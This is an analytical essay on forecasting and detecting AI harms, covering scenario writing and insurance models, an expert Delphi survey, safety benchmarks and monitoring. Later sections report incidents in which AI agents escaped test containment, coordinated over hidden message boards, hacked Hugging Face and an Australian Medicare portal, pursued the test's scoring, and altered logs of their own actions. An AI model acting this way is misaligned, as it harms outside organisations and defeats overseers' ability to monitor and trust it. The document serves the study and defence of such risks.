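Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the US Treasury sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack and asks how much it would cost them. Carpenter and colleagues open *Dark Speculation* with one of these descriptions, which specifies a street corner in Atlanta, the time of day, the wind and the area affected. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers' claims, although no attack of that kind had happened in any city.

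The precise location makes the insurers' answers comparable. If the Treasury asked about "a major attack on an American city", two insurers might give different figures simply because they pictured different attacks.

Participants in the exercise mainly estimate losses, not probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, which they call dark speculation. It would also include probabilities and would continue for as long as new scenarios were worth producing.

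### Observed, imagined and unimagined events

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into three groups: events people have observed, events people have imagined but not observed, and events nobody has yet imagined. They label the last group *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". Scenario writers try to imagine events before they happen. In the model, nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it, which is an optimistic assumption about how well institutions remember.

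A harm is no longer deeply ambiguous once someone has written a scenario for it. Underwriters, who decide what an insurer should charge, then estimate the harm's probability without a record of past cases.

A scenario lists the actors (people, machines and nature), what each does, in what order, and in what setting. For example, suppose an AI agent maintains software for four large banks. On the last Friday before Christmas it sends all four a faulty update, and card payments fail across the country for three days. If people normally spend $2 billion a day by card, and shops never recover a quarter of the missed sales, they lose $1.5 billion in sales.

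This is a full specification with an obvious sign, since every card reader would show an error. It also includes a point at which the banks could have prevented most of the harm by installing the update one at a time. Only the first would then have failed, and the loss would have been about $375 million. Carpenter and colleagues want scenarios to include such turning points because they help people identify precautions. Staggering the updates might be worthwhile even if nobody could agree on how likely the scenario was.

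### The six-step cycle

An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit or a government body, runs the process together with a community of underwriters.

1. The agency's writers produce one scenario.
2. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real catastrophes and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events into a new figure for the expected loss.
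5. The agency publishes the scenario and the estimates.
6. The writers start on another scenario, and the cycle repeats.

The agency should continue until the expense of another round exceeds its benefits, which include better estimates and new ideas for prevention. Carpenter and colleagues expect the gains to be largest early on, and smaller if other analysts would have thought of the same events anyway. Returns may also diminish if underwriters learn from one power grid scenario most of what they need to know about the next. But if new technology keeps creating unfamiliar risks, there might never be a good time to stop.

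Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that if the scenarios are published, malicious people could learn from them, and an AI system working against its overseers might choose a harm that nobody had described. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder to share and combine information.

### The jump process

The mathematics extends the basic insurance model of random events with random losses. For a type of catastrophe k, Carpenter and colleagues write

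$$X_k(t) = \alpha_k t + \sigma_k w(t) - \sum_{n=1}^{N_k(t)} Z_{k,n}$$

The first term is a steady trend, and the second is a continuous random fluctuation around it. The sum is the total loss from catastrophes, where N is the number of catastrophes so far and Z is the size of each loss. A graph of X would drift and wobble, then drop suddenly at each catastrophe, which is why mathematicians call the last part a jump process. Each of the three groups of events has its own process of this kind, and the total risk is the sum of all three.

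The *process-knowable risk estimator* is the agency's figure in step 4. It includes only the jumps, and only those from observed and imagined events:

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = \sum_{\text{observed}} \hat{\lambda}_k \hat{\xi}_k + \sum_{\text{imagined}} \hat{\lambda}_k \hat{\xi}_k$$

Here λ̂ is the estimated number of events a year, and ξ̂ is the estimated average loss from each. Analysts can calculate both from records of observed events, but they have to rely on the underwriters for imagined events.

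Carpenter and colleagues deliberately leave out the trend and the fluctuation to concentrate on surprises. This suits an insurer worried about a sudden disaster, but it excludes much of what makes some harms societal. If trust in elections fell by 2 percentage points a year, the loss would appear in the trend and never as a jump. The method therefore suits Kasirzadeh's decisive risks better than accumulative ones.

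### A worked example

Suppose that one catastrophe belongs to each group, with these invented figures:

| Kind of event | Expected number a year | Loss from each | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.1 | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Imagined | 0.01 | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Unimagined | 0.005 | $400 billion | $2 billion |

An analyst who counts only past losses expects losses of $0.1 billion a year. Dark speculation raises the estimate sixfold to $0.6 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the true figure of $2.6 billion. Nobody could calculate the true figure, because nobody would know what to put in the last row.

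The baseline is even more misleading about how much losses vary. If each event causes a loss of fixed size, the variance of the yearly total is the sum of λZ² over the events. The standard deviation is therefore about $0.3 billion for observed events alone and $5 billion with the imagined event included, while the true value is about $29 billion. An insurer that based its reserves on the baseline would be unprepared for either of the larger catastrophes.

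Ordinary analysts might think of some catastrophes without a formal programme. Carpenter and colleagues represent this with π, the probability that they take an imagined event into account anyway. Their estimate then falls short of the agency's by

$$(1-\pi)\,\hat{\lambda}\,\hat{\xi}$$

With π = 0.4, they would expect a loss of $0.3 billion a year, and the programme would add another $0.3 billion. The baseline of $0.1 billion corresponds to π = 0.

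This result depends on how Carpenter and colleagues measure error. They compare the ordinary analyst's estimate with the agency's own, so in their basic model the agency can't do worse than the analyst. They allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss estimates, but assume that these mistakes average out to zero.

Suppose instead that the underwriters expect the imagined catastrophe once in 10 years, when the true rate is once in 100 years. The agency's estimate becomes $5.1 billion, which is $2.5 billion too high. The baseline was too low by the same amount, so overstating the rate tenfold leaves the agency's estimate no more accurate than the baseline. If the agency is judged only against the $0.6 billion that it could have known about, its estimate is worse than the baseline whenever the underwriters overstate the catastrophe's rate by more than a factor of two.

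Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none, as long as it generates new scenarios. This is plausible for the list of possible events, since a longer list gives people more to prepare for, but it does not follow that a biased dollar figure is better than none.

### Why writers do not price their own scenarios

One reason to keep writers and underwriters separate is that writers may exaggerate the risk. Their task is to imagine something terrible, and someone who has spent weeks making a story coherent may come to find it convincing. Underwriters can accept the story as written and still judge it extremely unlikely.

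Separating the size of a loss from its probability matters most for very large catastrophes. Suppose a regulator would halt the release of new AI models if the expected loss exceeded $20 billion a year, and a writer describes a disaster costing $10 trillion. If its probability is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $100 billion and the regulator halts releases. If its probability is one in a million, the expected loss is $10 million and the scenario makes almost no difference. The decision depends entirely on the probability, which nobody can look up.

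Carpenter and colleagues call a catastrophe that would trigger such a decision a "red line event". They accept that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process could trigger the decision wrongly, and an analyst who had ignored the scenario would have done better. Calm underwriters would prevent this. But the mathematical version of the argument assumes that underwriters' errors get smaller as the imagined catastrophe gets larger. The opposite seems at least as likely, because underwriters have the least experience with the largest losses.

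Independence is also useful within each group. Carpenter and colleagues treat the rounds as independent, and note that a team that keeps returning to the same category may work faster but lose the benefit of different approaches to the problem.

### When detail misleads

Even when the two jobs are separated, a well-told story can still mislead underwriters. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which one group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. On average, the second group's estimates were higher. They should have been lower, because a Californian earthquake is only one possible cause of such a flood.

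This mistake is the *conjunction fallacy*, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. An earthquake gives the flood a cause, which makes the flood easier to picture. Dark speculation requires stories full of causes, which may make its scenarios seem more probable even though each added cause makes a scenario less probable.

Detailed scenarios also make the agency's estimates hard to add up. Card payments have almost no chance of failing on exactly the last Friday before Christmas, so if underwriters estimate the probability of that exact event, it adds almost nothing to the total, even if the worry is well founded. If they estimate the probability of any payment failure, perhaps 1 percent a year, a later scenario set on a Monday in March could add another 1 percent for the same danger. Carpenter and colleagues point out that analysts can add probabilities only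 for events that do not overlap, but none of the six steps includes a check for overlap.

The agency could address both difficulties by asking one group of underwriters about the detailed story and another about the class it belongs to. If the story received the higher probability, at least one estimate would be wrong. The agency would count the estimate for the class only once in the total, and use the details to work out losses and precautions.

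Attention can also drift towards dramatic stories. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a complaint that claims about AI and terrorism often reflect "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use". CSIS itself expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Scenarios about single spectacular attacks would be a poor guide to that kind of change.

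### Asking 272 experts

Researchers can set a level of harm and ask experts how likely it is, instead of writing a scenario and asking how much harm it would do. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this with 272 experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository as their list of risks.

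They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to a famous colleague. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed them all. Each expert assessed only the risks they claimed to know about.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert could, for example, put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". The experts did this for two futures, one in which governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks and one with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

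With no further measures, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, all 24 stayed at 5 percent or more, and five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The table gives four of the highest-rated risks.

| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Catastrophe by 2030, no further measures | Catastrophe by 2030, with mitigations |
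|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

The last column is hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately did not specify the mitigations. One expert may have imagined better security at a few companies, while another may have imagined a new regulator. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these differences add noise to the comparison.

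### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale covers ten areas of harm. A catastrophe could mean, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", or a worldwide loss of privacy. Experts gave a single set of probabilities for each risk, so readers cannot tell from an average of 18 percent which of these outcomes the experts had in mind or how they expected it to happen.

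The outcomes are far from equally bad. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each life at $100,000. US regulators commonly use around $10 million per life, which would make $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

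The scale also omits some financial losses. "Severe" losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The researchers originally started the top level at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. They chose not to add a sixth level to fill the gap because it would have made the survey more demanding.

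Some experts may also have counted an accumulation of ordinary losses as a catastrophe. One wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion over five years. If that was the reasoning, a "catastrophe" could consist of millions of unfair decisions about jobs and loans, without any single disaster. That may be a reasonable use of the word, and it includes harms that dark speculation would miss, but readers who picture a sudden collapse will misunderstand the result.

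Another expert asked whether the harm should be measured against a world without AI. Suppose a medical model causes 100 deaths a year by underestimating some patients' need for treatment, and the doctors it replaced caused 150 in the same way. The model causes 100 deaths a year if its errors are counted alone, but prevents 50 a year compared with the doctors. Experts who counted differently would disagree about the harm even if they expected the same events.

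### Who answered

Of the 826 experts invited directly or referred by colleagues, 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves on a public form or heard about the survey through professional networks, and the researchers could not calculate a response rate for them.

A low response rate matters if people who worry about AI are more willing to spend hours answering questions about it. Suppose a fifth of the experts invited to a survey replied, and they put the probability of some catastrophe at 15 percent on average, while those who didn't reply would have said 3 percent. The average for everyone invited would be 5.4 percent, but the published figure would be 15 percent. Nobody knows how large the gap is, or whether there is one. Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may be more concerned than other experts, and that specialists may be especially concerned about their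 own subject.

They also point out that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than successful general forecasters do. They say the study's results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is weak support, because estimates of 1 percent and 10 percent agree by that standard but might lead to very different policies.

Some results depend on few experts. Only 34 claimed knowledge of environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues describe 10 percent as a reference level for comparing risks, and say that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. The ranking of the risks is therefore more informative than the number above 10 percent.

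### Categories that overlap

In a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers warned against combining the study's figures, because the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact. For example, the study does not support the calculation that 18 risks, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, together give a 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent, chance of at least one. That calculation assumes the risks are independent.

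Dangerous capabilities and weapons are the clearest example of overlapping categories. A footnote in the paper says that an AI system helping someone to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. The supplementary material, however, says that the taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive so that experts would rate clearly distinct risks. The footnote is more accurate, because an expert worried about one such attack could have counted it under both categories, and perhaps also under competition between developers.

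If the estimates are right, they show only that the chance of some catastrophe is at least 21.5 percent, the highest estimate for any single risk. Thompson, one of the researchers, said in the press release that the nuclear power or aviation industries would not tolerate risks of 10 percent. He is probably right about those industries, but their engineers can test components, while the paper describes its percentages as summaries of what experts believe.

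### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people assume that a project has failed or a disaster has happened, then work out how, without having to agree first on its probability. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published one in October 2026 about a major AI-assisted terrorist attack. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and one of the researchers, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that they want to help prevent such an attack and, if one happens anyway, to make the discussion about it more informed so that people can prevent the next.

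The second aim is unusual, because a hazard analysis or an insurance estimate is mostly useful before the event. A pre-mortem could also help a government that has to write new rules within weeks of an attack, when it has little time to investigate which safeguards were missing.

The researchers define a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from some frontier AI laws. An attack that killed 60 people would count as major in the pre-mortem but only as "substantial", the middle of five levels, in the Delphi study. Because the two projects use different scales, their conclusions about catastrophe cannot confirm or contradict each other.

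Casper thinks some features of an attack are fairly easy to predict. Companies and government institutes are mainly concerned about biological, chemical and cyber risks. He expects the AI model involved to be either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a poorly safeguarded model that its developer controls. He is much less sure about timing. He sees credible risks within months or a year or two, but says it is hard to identify a particular event as being a few months away.

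This specification is moderately detailed. It leaves out the attacker, the target and the date, but describes the pathway well enough for a developer to check its own safeguards. Its weakness is that a good explanation of an imagined attack is not evidence that the attack will happen. Casper also told the Harvard Gazette that "something's eventually going to happen", a prediction with no deadline, so a year without an incident could not prove it wrong.

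### Who does the imagining

Experts who read the same papers may overlook the same harms. Carpenter and colleagues expect scenario writers to favour events that resemble earlier ones or belong to fields they know well. They recommend varied teams and audits of how these teams come up with scenarios, but accept that some blind spots would remain.

The Delphi panel's experts came from 37 countries, but 79 percent of those whose region the researchers recorded were from Europe or North America. Three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. More rounds of discussion could not add knowledge that nobody on the panel had.

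The design of a survey can also exclude a harm. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems that might be able to suffer, but none of the ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems. The researchers told experts to adapt the human rights column. Several experts said their answers reflected confusion about the question, and the researchers left this risk out of their main charts. They warn against taking its low ratings to mean that experts consider it unimportant.

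People without professional expertise could fill some of the gaps. In the hiring example, an applicant who receives five refusals within minutes may suspect that the same software produced them. She might describe this pathway to harm before any of the employers noticed it. She would find it harder to estimate how many other people were affected, so her account would be more useful to a scenario writer than to an underwriter.

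Carpenter and colleagues also suggest that language models could write scenarios, alone or with people. A model could produce thousands with little effort, but underwriters would still have to assess each one, and many might be variations on stories in its training text. Using the same model to write scenarios and estimate their probability would also remove the separation between those two tasks, which is supposed to guard against exaggeration.

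The Delphi researchers used a language model for a smaller task, summarising experts' comments for the rest of the panel. A summary tends to keep the points that many people make, so it may omit an unfamiliar harm that appears in only one comment. The researchers reduced this risk by also showing the panel the original comments.

### Whether anyone can check the estimates

A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain on 1,000 days can check whether it rained on about 100 of them. Carpenter and colleagues concede that without a catastrophe there is no comparable "reality check" on underwriters' loss estimates. Estimates of a catastrophe's probability lack one too, because a year without the event is almost as likely if its annual chance is 1 percent as if it is 0.01 percent.

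A large collection of scenarios is easier to test than a single one. If underwriters gave 500 independent events a 1 percent annual chance each, they should expect about five a year. The chance of a year with none would be less than 1 percent, so such a year would be strong evidence that the probabilities were too high. But AI scenarios often share a cause, such as a fault in one widely used model, and 500 scenarios that all depended on the same fault would be little easier to test than one.

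The Delphi estimates run until September 2030, so researchers can compare them with what happens, but the comparison may reveal little about how accurate they were. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the risks were independent, there would still be a 15 percent chance of no catastrophe, and a higher chance if the risks tended to occur together. A catastrophe would support the estimates only if people could agree that AI had caused it and that it had crossed one of the ten thresholds.

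Underwriters could build a track record by estimating smaller, frequent events, such as software outages at a single bank. Good results would show that they can judge outages, though perhaps not the collapse of a national payment system. The precautions that a scenario suggests are easier to check than its probability. For example, four banks that agree to install updates one at a time can send a faulty but harmless update through the system and see whether it stops at the first bank.

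## Detecting harms that nobody listed, by testing and monitoring

Hazard analysts, scenario writers and expert panels have to think of a harm before they can address it. Someone who watches an AI system closely might instead notice a harm as it begins and act before it grows. Circuit breakers on stock exchanges already work this way. If this worked for AI, governments and companies would have much less to specify in advance.

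### Six ways to notice a harm

| Method | What it can reveal | When | What someone must specify first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a named harm | Whether a model can or will do one dangerous thing | Before release | The harm, and a score that stands for it |
| Open-ended testing | Behaviour the testers did not expect | Before release | What counts as worth reporting |
| Staged release | Problems that appear only with real users | While few people are exposed | What to compare between users and non-users |
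| Monitoring of use | Rare behaviour and unusual patterns | During use, or later from stored records | Which activity to record and what should raise an alarm |
| Incident reporting | Harm that somebody has noticed and linked to AI | After the harm | What counts as an incident and who must report it |
| Population indicators | A change across a whole society | Often years later | What to measure and what level to compare it with |

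Only a test for a named harm needs a description of the harm itself. The other methods can work when nobody knows the pathway, but they still need some sign of trouble, which is one of the four parts of a specification.

### What safety benchmarks look for

A benchmark is a standard test, usually a fixed set of scored tasks, for comparing AI models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They sorted the benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk and whether people understand it, meaning they have evidence of how it happens. Risk managers call this scheme the Rumsfeld matrix.

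| Group | Aware of the risk | Understand it | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | 170 | Fixed prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | 33 | Automated searches for new prompts that do so |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | 5 | Poor performance on data unlike the training data |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | 2 | Herding among groups of AI agents |

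Thirty-three benchmarks dealt with behaviour that people anticipated but understood poorly, and only two, or about 1 percent, dealt with behaviour that nobody had foreseen. One of the two used a language model to generate the tests. The other had several models interact to see what happened.

Developers may spend more of their effort looking for surprises than the 1 percent figure suggests, because a tester can spend a week trying to provoke strange behaviour and never turn the results into a benchmark. But outsiders rely mostly on published scores, from which they can learn very little about unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they cover, so readers of the others have to work out for themselves what a good score leaves out.

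Even for a named harm, a test score alone does not measure risk. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. In their example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1 percent of requests for hateful or toxic content and 80.6 percent of those involving violence or extremism. These requests made up 0.14 and 0.79 percent of real queries, respectively. The formula gives about 7 failures per 100,000 queries for hateful content and about 150 for violence. The paper prints a figure for violence more than seven times higher, which does not follow from its formula. This calculation is impossible for an unnamed harm because nobody would know which requests to count.

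### The price of not knowing where to look

In an open-ended test of the biased hiring model, a tester might vary 1,000 features of a job application, from the applicant's name to the font, and look for any link with the score. If none of the features mattered, about 50 would still appear to matter by chance at the usual 5 percent significance level. A tester who suspected ethnic bias from the start could check one feature, with only a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

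The tester can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence for each feature. The test then needs about three times as many applications to keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5 percent and still have an 80 percent chance of detecting a given real effect. That is a manageable increase when software can generate the applications. The tester must still have included the right feature among the 1,000, and must recognise that a link with ethnicity is a problem, while a link with relevant experience shows the model working as intended.

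Rare behaviour is harder to find before release. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 test runs have only about a 10 percent chance of showing it. In a limited release with a million uses a day, it would happen about 100 times a day, and monitoring could detect it. Monitoring real use also avoids the problem that models can increasingly tell tests from ordinary work.

But staged release can miss the features that make a harm societal. A trial of the hiring model at one employer could reveal its bias, but not that five employers using it would all reject the same people. Small trials also can't reveal other harms that appear only once most people or institutions depend on the same system.

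### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

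OpenAI invited outside investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Several parts of the incident were clearly familiar, although OpenAI's summary does not compare it with earlier lists of risks. Developers had already named AI hacking as a danger, and OpenAI ran the tests to measure hacking ability. Researchers had also known for years that AI systems find unintended ways to score well. OpenAI recalls an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Escape was also a known risk, since preventing it is one reason to run tests on isolated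 computers.

The way these dangers combined was much less familiar. Agents with separate tasks divided up work and adopted goals from one another. Only a few of the documents in the AI Risk Repository had covered interactions between AI systems, and OpenAI cites no earlier risk list that described agents with unrelated tasks working together against an outside company.

The agents' apparent motive was also unusual. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI emphasizes looking up solutions more, but reports that many agents continued the attack after they had the correct answer. These agents had misjudged the scoring, and the extra effort could not have improved their results. An assessor who had listed every element of the incident could still have missed this pathway.

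### Warnings without an interpretation

OpenAI could have detected the problem earlier. An agent left the first known message for other agents on 12 May. In late May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the message board. The people leading that response did not know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

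The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI linked it to the breach the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

People at OpenAI saw an early form of the problem about six weeks before the attack, but they had no shared idea of what it meant and no rule about whom to tell. The July team recognised the problem as an outage caused by a security flaw, and fixed that. Carlucci and colleagues' hazard analysis includes a late warning of this kind.

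OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from this incident. The result is therefore good evidence that monitoring could catch a repeat, but weaker evidence that it would catch misbehaviour nobody expected.

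Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had looked for ways to alter the logs of their own actions, and had managed to alter parts of them in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. All the alterations METR saw were small. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

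### The Australian Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into a government website in June. Someone had asked it to research medical spending, and it obtained non-public data from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the dates below from documents tabled in parliament, and the date of the public announcement comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

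| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gains access | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
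| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

The harm appears to have been small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything. But Services Australia did not notice the breach by itself, which is discouraging for detection. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

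The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI found the June breach while reviewing old records after the July attack on Hugging Face. The company had learned from the July attack what to look for, so detecting one harm helped it specify and find another.

This kind of search requires someone to have kept the records, and it is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, and it has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Watching agents as they work is much faster. Kwon told the hearing that alarms now sound when a model in testing uses the internet in a way it should not, and that OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). The company had specified unexpected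 internet activity as the sign of trouble, so it did not have to predict which website an agent would target.

### What incident reports leave out

Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before a developer discloses it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published their findings. The wiki had been so quiet that people could see something odd had happened without a theory of harm, but the same number of posts might have gone unnoticed on a busy social network.

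Incident databases collect such discoveries so that people can look for patterns. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels events described in news articles as incidents or hazards. Its entry on the escaped agents, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary and an explanation of the label. A monitor that relies on the news could not have included the Medicare breach until its public announcement, 97 days after it happened.

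Interpreting even a complete incident database requires information about how much AI is used. If reported incidents rise from 100 to 150 a year while use of AI doubles, incidents per use have fallen by a quarter. If people have also become more likely to report incidents, the true rate has fallen further. Without such information, a government could mistake growth in AI use, or better reporting, for growing danger.

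Companies could report incidents themselves, but they first have to agree on what to report. After the wiki episode, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour in training, testing and use, according to Raphael Satter of Reuters. On 16 September, the company published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

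Australia is considering a mandatory scheme for cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A duty to report promptly could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email to Services Australia, but shortening the 54 days before that record would also have required a duty to look for such incidents.

### Noticing a change in a whole population

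Some harms produce no incident to report. Susan Leavy, a senior adviser on the International AI Safety Report, told IBM that people were giving up their autonomy to algorithms voluntarily and in a "mundane" way. To detect such a change, researchers would have to compare people who use a technology with people who don't.

Suppose that 10 percent of non-users are severely lonely, and that an AI product raises the figure to 10.5 percent among its users. Researchers want an 80 percent chance of noticing this difference, known as 80 percent power, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

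$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.105, n is about 58,000. A survey with 10,000 people in each group would detect the difference only about one time in five. If all 50 million adults in a country used the product, the extra half a percentage point would mean 250,000 more severely lonely people.

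Once nearly everyone uses the product, researchers have no suitable comparison group. The few people who still avoid it probably differ in other ways, such as age or income. Researchers could compare the population with its own past, but a recession or a change in housing costs might also have made people lonelier. A larger survey would measure the rise in loneliness more precisely but would not reveal its cause.

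People who never use chatbots may also become lonelier if their friends who do use them go out less. Suppose this raises the rate of loneliness among non-users to 10.3 percent. The total harm is then larger but harder to detect, because the gap between users and non-users shrinks to 0.2 percentage points and researchers need about 366,000 people in each group to notice it.

Releasing the product in some regions before others would preserve a comparison group for a while. But people in the same region share schools, employers and news, so their survey answers are correlated. If the correlation is only 0.001, ten regions provide less information than 10,000 independent people, even if researchers survey every resident. Researchers would need at least 58 regions in each group, and the delay would have to last long enough for the harm to appear.

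### A voting experiment with 61 million people

The political mobilisation experiment that Kommerskollegium cites shows how difficult this is. During the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook encouraged almost all of 61 million users to vote and withheld the message from about 1 percent. The researchers matched around a tenth of the users to public voting records. Turnout among people who saw a message with pictures of friends who had voted was about 0.4 percentage points higher than among those who saw no message, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points.

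So even with 61 million participants, the plausible effect ranged from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. The researchers estimated that most of the additional votes came from friends of people who had seen the message, the same kind of spillover that complicates the loneliness example.

Kommerskollegium's use of the result is open to dispute, because the experiment tested a single message on one day rather than years of personalised recommendations. The experiment was also possible only because Facebook could withhold the message from some users, and nobody can withhold a change in a country's political culture from 1 percent of its citizens.

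Simple opinion surveys are cheaper but harder to interpret. In August 2026, a JWS Research survey reported by The Straits Times found that 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity. This gives researchers a baseline from before the public learned of the Medicare breach. If the share who saw AI as a risk later rose to 50 percent, researchers would have to decide whether the breach caused the rise and whether greater caution about AI was a harm.

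### Harms that grow faster than the response

Detection helps only if people can act before the harm becomes too large. A harm that doubles every ten days would grow more than 300-fold over the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, but by only about 15 percent over 48 hours. For harms that grow this way, faster reporting may do more good than listing more harms in advance.

Detecting a harm quickly doesn't help if the harm is already complete when its first sign appears. Monitoring lets people stop a faulty software update after it reaches one bank, but it can't help those already killed in a terrorist attack. If the first event could be a catastrophe, people have to anticipate it or restrict the capability that makes it possible.

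Slow harms, such as loneliness or dependence on AI, may begin small enough to leave plenty of time to respond, but researchers may need years to confirm an increase. By then, as Collingridge warned, the technology may be expensive to change.

When a harm begins small, leaves a trace and can be reversed, detection can replace much of the work of predicting how it would come about. People must still decide what deserves protection and what counts as a sign of trouble, and someone must have the authority to respond. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They can do this without knowing what harm the agent might cause, but someone must already have decided which alerts are that severe.

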